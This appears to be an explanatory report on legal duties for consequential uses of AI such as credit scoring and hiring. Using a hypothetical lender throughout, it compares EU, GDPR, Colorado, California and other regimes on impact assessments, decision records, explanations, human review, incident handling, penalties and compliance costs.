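# Impact assessments, decision records, explanations, human review and incident handling for consequential uses of AI

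## What counts as a consequential use of AI, and what is required of it

A use of AI is consequential when it makes or influences a decision that seriously affects a person's opportunities, services or rights. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, employers to rank job candidates, landlords to screen tenants, and public agencies to check who qualifies for benefits. These systems range from simple statistical scorecards to large language models. An error affects a particular person, who usually cannot see how the system works and may not know it exists.

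Legislators in the European Union and several US states have adopted broadly similar duties for consequential uses of AI. An organisation may have to assess the likely harms beforehand, keep records of what the system does, explain refusals, have a person reconsider them, and deal with failures. Whether any of these duties apply depends on the legal test for a consequential use, and the tests differ more than the similar wording of the laws suggests.

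### The parties

The developer builds or sells the AI system (EU law calls it the "provider"). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people, such as a lender or an employer. The affected person is the person the deployer makes the decision about.

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 loan applications a year. A vendor's model scores each applicant, and the lender's software automatically refuses anyone who scores under 620. One applicant scores 596 and is refused. The vendor is the developer, the lender is the deployer and the applicant is the affected person. The refusal is an adverse outcome, a category that also includes withdrawals, reductions and materially worse terms. Neither firm can account for the refusal on its own, because the lender chose the cut-off and the vendor knows how the model arrives at a score.

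These roles can overlap or be hard to assign. A bank that builds a scoring model and uses it on its own customers is both provider and deployer under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a statute on automated decisions that applies from January 2027, the same bank is only a deployer, because the definition of a developer excludes firms that build a system purely for internal use. A firm can also become a developer by deliberately modifying an ordinary tool into one for consequential decisions. Some vendors run the system themselves and pass on only the result. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public whether the staffing agency or the employer owes a rejected candidate an explanation when the agency operates the tool and the employer relies on its output.

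### The duties in the order they arise

Before the system goes live, the deployer writes an impact assessment, an analysis of whom the planned use could harm, how badly, and what the deployer will do about it. The lender would want to know who tends to fall below 620, and how many of those people would have repaid. It needs the vendor's help to work this out, because the vendor knows what data went into the model and where the model performs badly. Colorado's statute requires developers to give deployers a list of intended uses and known harmful ones, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review.

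Once the system is running, the deployer keeps a decision record for each case, containing the inputs, the model version, the output, anything a human did, and the result. These records and the system's documents form the audit trail, which lets an outsider reconstruct what happened. People also supervise the system while it operates, which is called human oversight. The impact assessment shapes both the records and the oversight. If the lender identified applicants with short credit histories as a group at risk, it has to record enough to check later how that group fared.

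After an adverse outcome, the affected person may be entitled to an explanation and to human review, meaning that a person reconsiders the decision on request. The explanation needs to come first, because an applicant who does not know that an old debt lowered her score has no reason to mention that she paid it off. The reviewer needs the decision record. Under Colorado's statute, a reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the main factors behind it. If the lender stored only the word "refused", no reviewer could meet these requirements for the applicant with a score of 596. Some of the material again has to come from the vendor, and Colorado requires a deployer to identify the model's version and the sources of its data only to the extent that the developer has passed that information on.

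Incident handling covers system failures, which can affect many people at once. Suppose a software update garbles the income field in a lender's system. The lender might wrongly refuse thousands of applicants before anyone notices, and it would have to search its decision records by model version and date to find them. Human review can give early warning, since a run of reversed refusals with the same cause points to a fault in the system. The EU AI Act classes the gravest failures as serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of duties to protect fundamental rights. A failure of any size is reason to reopen the impact assessment, which either omitted or underestimated the risk.

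Some laws require only some of these measures. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, required annual impact assessments. *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, notes that the 2026 rewrite removed them along with the other governance duties. A Colorado lender will still have to explain and reconsider its AI system's decisions, but the rewritten law will not require it to study the system's effects.

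### Colorado: seven domains and "materially influence"

Colorado's statutory test begins with the subject of the decision, which must fall within one of seven domains: education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A decision within a domain counts if it concerns access, eligibility, selection or compensation. A decision about price or other terms counts only if it is likely to delay, effectively deny, materially limit or otherwise fundamentally alter someone's access. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules that the Department of Law adopted extend the lending domain to loan servicing and debt collection, so a lender's treatment of existing borrowers may count as well as its treatment of applicants.

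In other areas, the statute covers less than its list suggests. Hospitals and health insurers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the statute except when they act as employers. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as compliant. The statute does not cover fraud prevention.

The harder part of the test is whether the system "materially influences" the decision. Its output must be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. The 2024 law covered any output that assisted a decision and could alter it. As ZwillGen points out, the output must now make an actual difference, which narrows the law. This also creates a problem of proof, because if a loan officer sees a score and then refuses the loan, people outside the bank may be unable to show that the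 score changed her mind.

The Colorado Department of Law proposed to deal with this by defining a trivial factor and creating a presumption. Under the stricter of its two proposed definitions, a factor is trivial only if its effect is trifling or incidental, however much weight other factors had. Under the looser one, a factor may be trivial if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. If an officer gives the score a tenth of the weight and the applicant's income and debts the rest, the stricter definition would bring the system under the law, while the looser one would probably leave it out. The Department chose the looser definition in its October draft. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce.

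Under the draft, however, an output about a person is presumed to have influenced the decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds. The objection is logically sound, but the Department seems to have responded by widening the presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the text adopted on 19 November. Under that wording, the presumption applies if the deployer reviewed the score before or during the decision, and a decision that went against the score is only one kind of evidence for rebutting it.

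The deployer can also rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided had independently reviewed substantial other information, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Staney describes a hiring example from the rules. The presumption applies to a manager who studies work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees their AI scores, though she can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot. So the careful reviewer whom Crenshaw had in mind can rebut the presumption, provided that someone wrote down what she did.

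None of this helps the invented lender, because no person looks at the file and a score under 620 decides the outcome. The lender might argue that 620 is its own fixed rule, since the October draft accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal. But the Department's example in August was a minimum grade average, which exists independently of any AI system. The lender applies its cut-off to the model's output, so the argument should fail.

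### California: has the technology replaced the human?

According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules on "significant decisions" apply to the provision or denial of services in five of the seven domains covered by Colorado's statute, leaving out insurance and government benefits. The rules, issued under California's Consumer Privacy Act, bind only businesses above certain thresholds, one of which is roughly $28 million in annual revenue, whereas Colorado's statute applies to organisations of any size.

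The larger difference is in which systems the rules cover. California's rules cover only a system that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. If such a person reviews every output, the system falls outside the rules. In Colorado, her review would not automatically exclude the system and would only give the deployer evidence for a rebuttal. ZwillGen thinks that a Colorado deployer whose staff really do examine every output alongside the inputs could argue that the system has no material influence.

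The lender's automatic refusals plainly meet California's test for the technology, but the rules may still not apply. The Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and this exemption covers most of the information in a consumer loan application. "Financial or lending services" therefore covers much less lending than the phrase suggests.

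### The EU AI Act: a list of purposes

The EU AI Act classes certain systems as "high-risk" according to their intended purpose. Annex III lists these purposes in eight areas, including education, employment, access to essential private and public services, law enforcement and migration. One entry covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those for detecting fraud. Because the classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, a vendor can know before the first sale whether its product is on the list. In Colorado and California, whether a system is covered can depend on how the deployer's staff use its output.

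Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The wording is close to Colorado's, but the Act ties it to four kinds of task. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has already finished, detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or carry out a preparatory task for an assessment. A provider that relies on one of these must document its reasoning. The exemption is not available to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring does this, so the vendor's model is high-risk even if it performs only one of the four tasks.

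### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is older than the AI Act and has no list of domains. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

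The word "solely" in Article 22 appeared to leave a large gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the figure to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. If that was right, Article 22 would rarely apply, because the agency made no decision and the bank could say that an employee had made it.

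The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court relied partly on a broad reading of the word "decision" and partly on the gap in protection that would otherwise result, since a bank that merely receives a score usually cannot explain it, and the agency that can explain it would have no duty to do so. (The Court later considered what an explanation must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.) The judgment does not define how heavily the third party must rely on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every instance, so it remains arguable whether the ruling covers scores that lenders treat as one consideration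 among several.

The invented lender is well outside that grey area. If the vendor calculates the scores for the lender, the vendor takes the Article 22 decision, because the lender follows every score under 620. If the lender runs the model itself, the lender takes the decision. The applicant has rights against whichever company takes it.

### A tool that only summarises files

Now suppose the lender stops using the score and buys a tool that condenses each application, with its payslips, bank statements and letters, into one page. The tool produces no score or recommendation. A loan officer reads the page and decides whether to approve the loan.

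In Colorado this is probably not a consequential use. The statute excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information "for human review of administrative processing". A loan decision may not count as administrative processing, but a separate exclusion covers systems that summarise for human review without producing a score, recommendation, prediction "or other inference" that materially influences the decision. The Colorado Department of Law proposed to define such an inference as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. Under that definition, a page that records three overdrafts since March would stay outside the law, but the law might cover one that describes the applicant's finances as erratic.

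In California, the answer depends on the officer's part in the decision. The tool has not replaced her if she checks the page against the file and is free to decide either way. But if she never opens the file, she has arguably not reviewed the "other relevant information", and the same software may have substantially replaced her.

Under the AI Act, a plain summary looks like a preparatory task, and the recitals give file-handling software as an example of one. But if the tool calls the applicant's finances erratic, it is evaluating her economic situation. That is profiling, so the exemption no longer applies, however careful the officer is. Article 22 of the GDPR seems not to apply as long as the officer makes a real decision. SCHUFA raises the question of how strongly the officer draws on the summary, but that case concerned a numerical probability, and a court would have to extend the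 ruling to cover prose.

| Test | Automatic refusal at 596 | Factual summary, officer checks the file | Summary with a verdict, officer reads nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Applies | Probably does not apply | Probably applies |
| California | Meets the test, but the financial-data exemption probably removes it | Does not apply | Arguably meets the test, with the same exemption |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Probably exempt | High-risk |
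| GDPR Article 22 | Applies | Does not apply | Arguable since SCHUFA |

The requirements for the factual summary are light in all four rows, perhaps too light, because any summary leaves things out. If the page lists the applicant's three overdrafts but omits her employer's letter apologising for paying her late, she could be refused the loan just as she could with a low score, and she would have no score to ask about.

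## The laws that require these safeguards, and when they apply

Rules on consequential uses of AI grew out of several older branches of law, and the branch usually determines who enforces the rules and whether an affected person can sue. The EU AI Act follows the pattern of product safety law, so most of its duties fall on the company that supplies the system. The GDPR and its UK version protect people whose personal data an organisation uses. Colorado treats a breach of its AI statute as a deceptive trade practice, and California attached its rules to a consumer privacy law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI that took effect in January 2026, covers "high-impact" uses such as loan screening and hiring.

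Two governments have also set rules that bind their own agencies but not private companies such as lenders. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum sets minimum practices for high-impact AI and gave agencies a year to adopt them. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2020.

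In the table, "yes" means that the regime contains such a duty, often with exceptions.

| Regime | Applies from | Assessment | Records | Explanation | Human review | Incident reports | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Private right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses | 2 Dec 2027 | Yes, for some deployers | Yes | Yes | Oversight only | Yes | National market surveillance authorities; €15m or 3% of turnover for most duties | No express right to damages; consumer bodies can bring collective actions |
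| GDPR | May 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if solely automated | Personal data breaches only | Data protection authorities; €20m or 4% of turnover | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 Jan 2027 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if commercially reasonable | No | Attorney general; $20,000 per violation | No |
| California privacy rules | 1 Jan 2027; existing uses need an assessment by 31 Dec 2027 | Yes | Yes | On request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | No | Privacy agency and attorney general; about $2,700 per violation, $8,000 if intentional | Only for some data breaches |
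| US memo M-25-21 | Apr 2026 | Yes | Yes | No general duty | Yes, where appropriate | Internal monitoring | OMB and agency AI officers; agency must stop the use | No |
| Canada's Directive | Apr 2020 | Yes, published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal monitoring | Treasury Board Secretariat; administrative measures | No, but courts can review the decision |
| UK GDPR, as amended | Feb 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if solely automated | Personal data breaches only | Data protection regulator; £17.5m or 4% of turnover | Yes |
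| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Jan 2026 | Encouraged | Yes | Yes | Oversight; review under privacy law | Only for the largest models | Science ministry; 30m won, with no fines for at least the first year | No express right |

### Penalties and lawsuits

Article 99(4) of the AI Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a list of articles. The list omits Article 27, on impact assessments, and Article 86, on explanations, so each member state sets its own penalties for breaching those two, such as when a lender ignores a request for reasons. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems built on general-purpose models. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the Office can fine a company for infringing any applicable provision, including those missing from the list.

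The amendment also lowered the maximum fine for mid-sized firms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new category of companies that are too large to qualify as small businesses but have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. The maximum fine for these companies is the lower of the two limits. If the invented lender has 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million.

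Colorado's $20,000 penalty is far smaller than these figures, but state consumer law counts each affected consumer as a separate violation, so a lender that failed to send 1,000 required notices could in theory owe $20 million. It would probably pay far less in the early years. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the statute, notes that until 2030 a company has 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was intentional or repeated. A lender that sent the missing notices within that period would normally avoid a penalty, although some applicants might already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

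An applicant can take a lender to court for compensation under the GDPR, but her position under the AI Act is much weaker. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, describes the right to an explanation as the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. People can also complain to a market surveillance authority, but Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this counts as a remedy. Consumer organisations may have more success, since they have been able to bring collective actions under the Act since 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

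Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's AI statute, but an applicant who suspects discrimination can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination law. 葉 reports that the vendor and the lender would then share liability according to fault. The vendor is liable only if the lender used the system as the vendor intended.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. They depend on technical standards that tell suppliers how to comply, and the European standards bodies were behind schedule. Many member states had not set up regulators either. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

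The Commission wanted the duties to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this and chose fixed dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

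Fixed dates let companies plan, but the rules may take effect before the standards are ready. Regulators may not be ready either. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, predicted that most member states would miss the August 2026 deadline for setting up their market surveillance authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only five countries that had given the Commission a final contact point by the summer: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

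### Did the delay cover explanations and incident reports?

Three relevant articles of the Act have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 72 requires a provider to monitor its system after selling it, Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, and Article 86 gives an affected person the right to an explanation. All three are in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation defers only "Chapter III, Sections 1, 2, and 3". Everything else keeps its old date unless the Act provides otherwise. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also notes that the deferral is limited to Chapter III.

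An applicant whom a bank refused in September 2026 almost certainly cannot use Article 86 yet. The article covers only decisions based on a "high-risk" system, and Article 6, which makes the Annex III systems high-risk, is in one of the deferred sections. Her lawyer could still argue that she can use it, because Article 86 refers directly to Annex III and anyone can look up the list there.

Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in application, but the transitional rule in Article 111(2) leaves them almost nothing to apply to until 2 December 2027. If a high-risk system was on the market before the date on which Chapter III applies, "this Regulation" binds its provider and deployer only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. That wording refers to the whole Regulation, so it includes the three articles. For example, any credit-scoring system that a bank was using in September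 2026 must have been on the market before December 2027, so the articles do not apply to it unless its design later changes significantly.

This is an inference from the text, and a court could disagree, but it fits the Commission's timetable for guidance. The deadline for publishing guidance on monitoring under Article 72 is 2 September 2027, which would be oddly late if companies had needed it since August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice that predates the delay, gave August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting and offered draft guidance. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the final guidance had not appeared by the summer of 2026.

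### Systems already on the market

The transitional rule could also keep some systems outside the Act long after 2027. It applies by type and model, so it depends on when the first unit went on sale. If the vendor sells its scoring model to one lender in November 2027, it can sell the same model to other lenders in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design. The lenders would have no duties under Article 86 either, and their applicants would have to rely on the GDPR.

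This indefinite exemption does not cover high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A benefits office would eventually have to explain decisions based on an old system, while a private lender with an equally old one might not.

The rule gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major changes afterwards, even changes that would make a model fairer. The size of this effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Under the Act's recitals, the phrase is equivalent to "substantial modification", but credit models need regular retraining as the economy changes, and it is unclear when retraining would qualify. If it usually does, most old scoring models will come under the Act within a few years.

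### The proposed change to Article 22 of the GDPR

In the Digital Omnibus package, the Commission also proposes to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR to specify that a solely automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help the hypothetical lender, because an applicant could no longer dispute necessity by arguing that a loan officer could have read the file. The applicant would keep her right to human intervention.

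The proposal is not law. After the AI amendments took effect, White & Case reported that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR changes. The consultancy usd, in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement in the first half of 2027. For now, Article 22 still applies as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, the GDPR is the main source of rights for a refused applicant in the EU.

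### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad US state law on consequential uses of AI. Legislators set it to take effect in February 2026, then delayed it until June. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before it would have applied.

Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the 2024 act, dropped impact assessments and the act's central duty to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Under the 2024 act, a lender that sent every notice on time could still have broken the law by carelessly using a model that discriminated against Black applicants. The new law keeps the procedural duties (notice, records, explanation, correction of data and human review) and leaves discrimination to other laws.

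The legislature left much of the detail to the attorney general, who had to adopt rules before the statute's start date of 1 January 2027. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets out the timetable. The office took informal comments until 13 July and filed a first draft on 11 August. It promised a revised draft by 23 September but released it on 6 October, 20 days before the public hearing. The office adopted the rules on 19 November, which left companies six weeks to prepare.

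Technology and banking groups were among those that had complained at the hearing about the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In the US Chamber of Commerce's submission, Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. Failing that, the Chamber wanted a grace period or staged dates, with the most important duties, such as human review, coming first.

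Attorney General Phil Weiser's office offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not define those violations or bind future enforcement decisions. This is a fair objection, particularly because Weiser is due to leave office in January 2027. However, the 60-day period for correcting violations is in the statute, so it will bind his successor and gives companies some of the protection the Chamber wanted. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date for the rules in both Colorado and California.

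### xAI's lawsuit and federal pre-emption

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, a month before its repeal. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the litigation was continuing in October and that enforcement was suspended. The suspension is less certain, because the attorney general's rulemaking page, last updated around September, gives 1 January 2027 as the new act's start date and doesn't mention one. The two accounts may both be correct, since in October the old act had been repealed and the new one had not taken effect, leaving nothing to enforce. A suspension would matter only if it continued into January and covered the new statute, which imposes different duties from the one xAI originally challenged.

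The federal government could also block state rules through pre-emption, where federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's 2024 act as overreach. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress has not passed a law that displaces the Colorado or California rules.

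### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and checking compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500. The deployer would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The upper estimates total €22,500 in the first year, or about 23 cents for each of the invented lender's 100,000 applications.

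In a supporting study, the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated far higher costs for suppliers that lack a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year. A vendor can spread this cost over all its customers. A lender that built its own model and started from nothing could pay €4 per application in the first year, while a small lender with 1,000 applications would pay €400 each. The cost per application therefore depends heavily on a firm's size, which is a better reason to help small firms than to cut every firm's duties.

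These estimates are probably too low for the final Act, because they date from the original proposal. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that Parliament added the right to an explanation late in the negotiations.

In 2025 California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions. Its staff estimated that this would cut first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. Much of the saving therefore came from no longer covering those businesses, and people affected by their decisions lost the safeguards.

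Colorado has no comparable estimate. Crenshaw complained that the attorney general had published no quantitative analysis of costs. It asked for one before the office settled the deadline and the scope of the duties. State law lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules, but only within five days of their publication in the Colorado Register.

### The dispute over the burden

EU legislators accepted part of industry's argument. The amending regulation's recitals describe the compliance burden as heavier than expected and attribute this to the late arrival of standards and regulators. A vendor that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would require, and might have had to redo the work later. This is a good argument for a delay, but it does not show that the duties are excessive. CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE, which represent technology companies,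 called the deal a missed opportunity for deeper simplification, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

Businesses also object to duplication. Federal credit law already requires US lenders to send refused applicants a notice, and a second notice with slightly different contents would mostly add paperwork. Colorado's statute largely avoids this by accepting the federal notice if it also contains what the state requires.

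BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticised the EU deal for weakening key protections, according to the same wiki. In Colorado, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. Consumer groups won some points in Brussels. The Commission had proposed that providers should no longer have to register listed systems in a public EU database if they judge those systems not to be high-risk. The law firm Cooley notes that Parliament and the Council rejected this change. Without the database entries, outsiders would have struggled to find out which companies had exempted themselves.

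Estimates of compliance costs leave out what applicants lose when the law is delayed. During the EU's sixteen-month postponement, a lender the size of the invented one will decide on about 133,000 applications without being subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties. The GDPR still protects those applicants, so they lose only the protections the AI Act would have added.

How much that is worth depends on how many wrong refusals the extra duties would prevent, which the published cost estimates don't include. As a rough calculation, suppose the duties spared one applicant in a thousand a wrong refusal, or 100 people a year at the invented lender. At the Commission's estimate of €22,500, the benefit would cover the cost if each refusal would have cost the applicant €225, for instance in extra interest on a worse loan. At the €4 per application that a lender starting from nothing might pay, the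 loss to each applicant would have to be about €4,000.

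## Impact assessments before deployment

Deployers complete an impact assessment before launch, when they can still change the cut-off, buy a different model or abandon the project without having harmed anyone. The document's name and required level of detail vary by law, but the work is similar.

### How the lender would assess its scoring model

The hypothetical lender starts by describing how it will use the model. The vendor's manual describes a model that estimates the risk of default, but the lender plans to automatically refuse every applicant who scores under 620. The assessment has to cover that plan as well as the model. The lender also describes its current process, in which loan officers read each application, so that it can compare the new system with it.

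Next it identifies the people the system could harm. Every applicant is at some risk, but the model relies heavily on credit history, so it may give people low scores just because they have little of it. These people include young adults, recent immigrants, and people whose former spouse held the accounts.

For each group, the lender lists the possible harms and estimates their likelihood and severity. A wrongly refused applicant will often pay more interest elsewhere, and occasionally she will miss a rent payment and lose her home. Many assessors grade likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This is quick, but it gives a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 5), so keeping the two grades separate is safer.

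The likelihoods are guesses until the lender tests the model. Suppose it runs the model on 10,000 past borrowers and checks the scores against what happened to their loans. Of the 1,000 borrowers who had short credit histories when they applied, 800 repaid, and the model scores 240 of those 800 under 620. Of the other 9,000 borrowers, 8,100 repaid, and the model scores 810 of them under 620. The system would have refused 30% of the reliable borrowers with short histories and 10% of the other reliable borrowers. If a year's 100,000 applicants resemble the sample, the lender will wrongly refuse 2,400 people with short histories and 8,100 others. The sample has a serious flaw, though. It contains only people whom loan officers approved, so the lender learns little from it about the applicants they used to turn away.

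The lender then chooses safeguards. It could send applicants with short histories who score between 560 and 619 to a loan officer, who would look at their bank statements. If 180 of the 240 reliable borrowers fall in that band and the officers approve two-thirds of them, the error rate for the group drops from 30% to 15%, or 1,200 people a year. Reviewing the 3,000 files a year in the band for half an hour each would take 1,500 hours, a little less than one full-time job.

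If the lender's loan officers currently refuse only 12% of reliable applicants with short histories, the new system would still be worse for that group. The lender could accept this because the system is cheaper and faster, let the model approve loans automatically but leave all refusals to people, or drop the project. An assessment that could not have changed the lender's plans was probably written too late.

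Someone with the authority to stop the launch signs the assessment, which records the date and the model version. The signature identifies a person who knew about the 1,200 expected errors and accepted them. The document also lists the events that require a new assessment, such as a retrained model, a different cut-off, a new loan product or a serious failure. The lender can add a numerical threshold, such as an error rate above 18% for applicants with short credit histories.

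### The EU's two assessments

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to score creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A lender that uses AI for credit scoring must therefore complete one from December 2027. A private employer that uses AI to rank job candidates generally does not have to, even though the Act also classes its system as high-risk.

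The assessment has six elements:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints

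Article 27 does not require the deployer to test the system, grade the risks or record a decision on whether to proceed. The lender could accurately describe the danger to applicants with short histories, give no figures, and still launch the system. It would have to notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must develop. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of the duty and proposes the main elements of a template.

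The GDPR's data protection impact assessment is older and covers more organisations. Article 35 requires one whenever the processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people. It specifically lists systematic, automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to deal with them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can prohibit the processing. That power makes Article 35 stricter than Article 27 in one important respect.

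A lender has to do both a fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment, and much of their content overlaps. Under the older wording of Article 27, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment. The newer text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* lets the deployer cross-reference the data protection assessment or copy the relevant parts. That saves work, but a data protection assessment that concentrates on security and data leaks will contain little about wrongful refusals.

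### California, US federal agencies and the ISO standard

Section 7152 of California's privacy rules requires a business to document its purpose, the categories of sensitive personal information it will use, the benefits, the negative effects on privacy and the safeguards. The business must also name the people who reviewed and approved the assessment. The California Privacy Protection Agency cut draft requirements to explain how the safeguards address the identified harms, examine the quality of the data and evaluate the need for human involvement, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

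The agency also weakened the link between the assessment and the decision. Its draft prohibited processing if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits, whereas the final text describes restricting or prohibiting such processing as the "goal" of an assessment.

A business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it as soon as feasible after a material change, no later than 45 days afterward. Since January 2026, businesses have had to assess new uses before starting them. They have until 31 December 2027 to assess existing uses. The first filings are due on 1 April 2028. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, each filing names a contact person and gives the period covered, the number of assessments for each type of activity, and the categories of information involved. The regulator has to request the full report to find out what a business concluded.

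OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI under realistic conditions before using it, and to write an assessment that covers the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the likely effects on the public, the costs, and the plan for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

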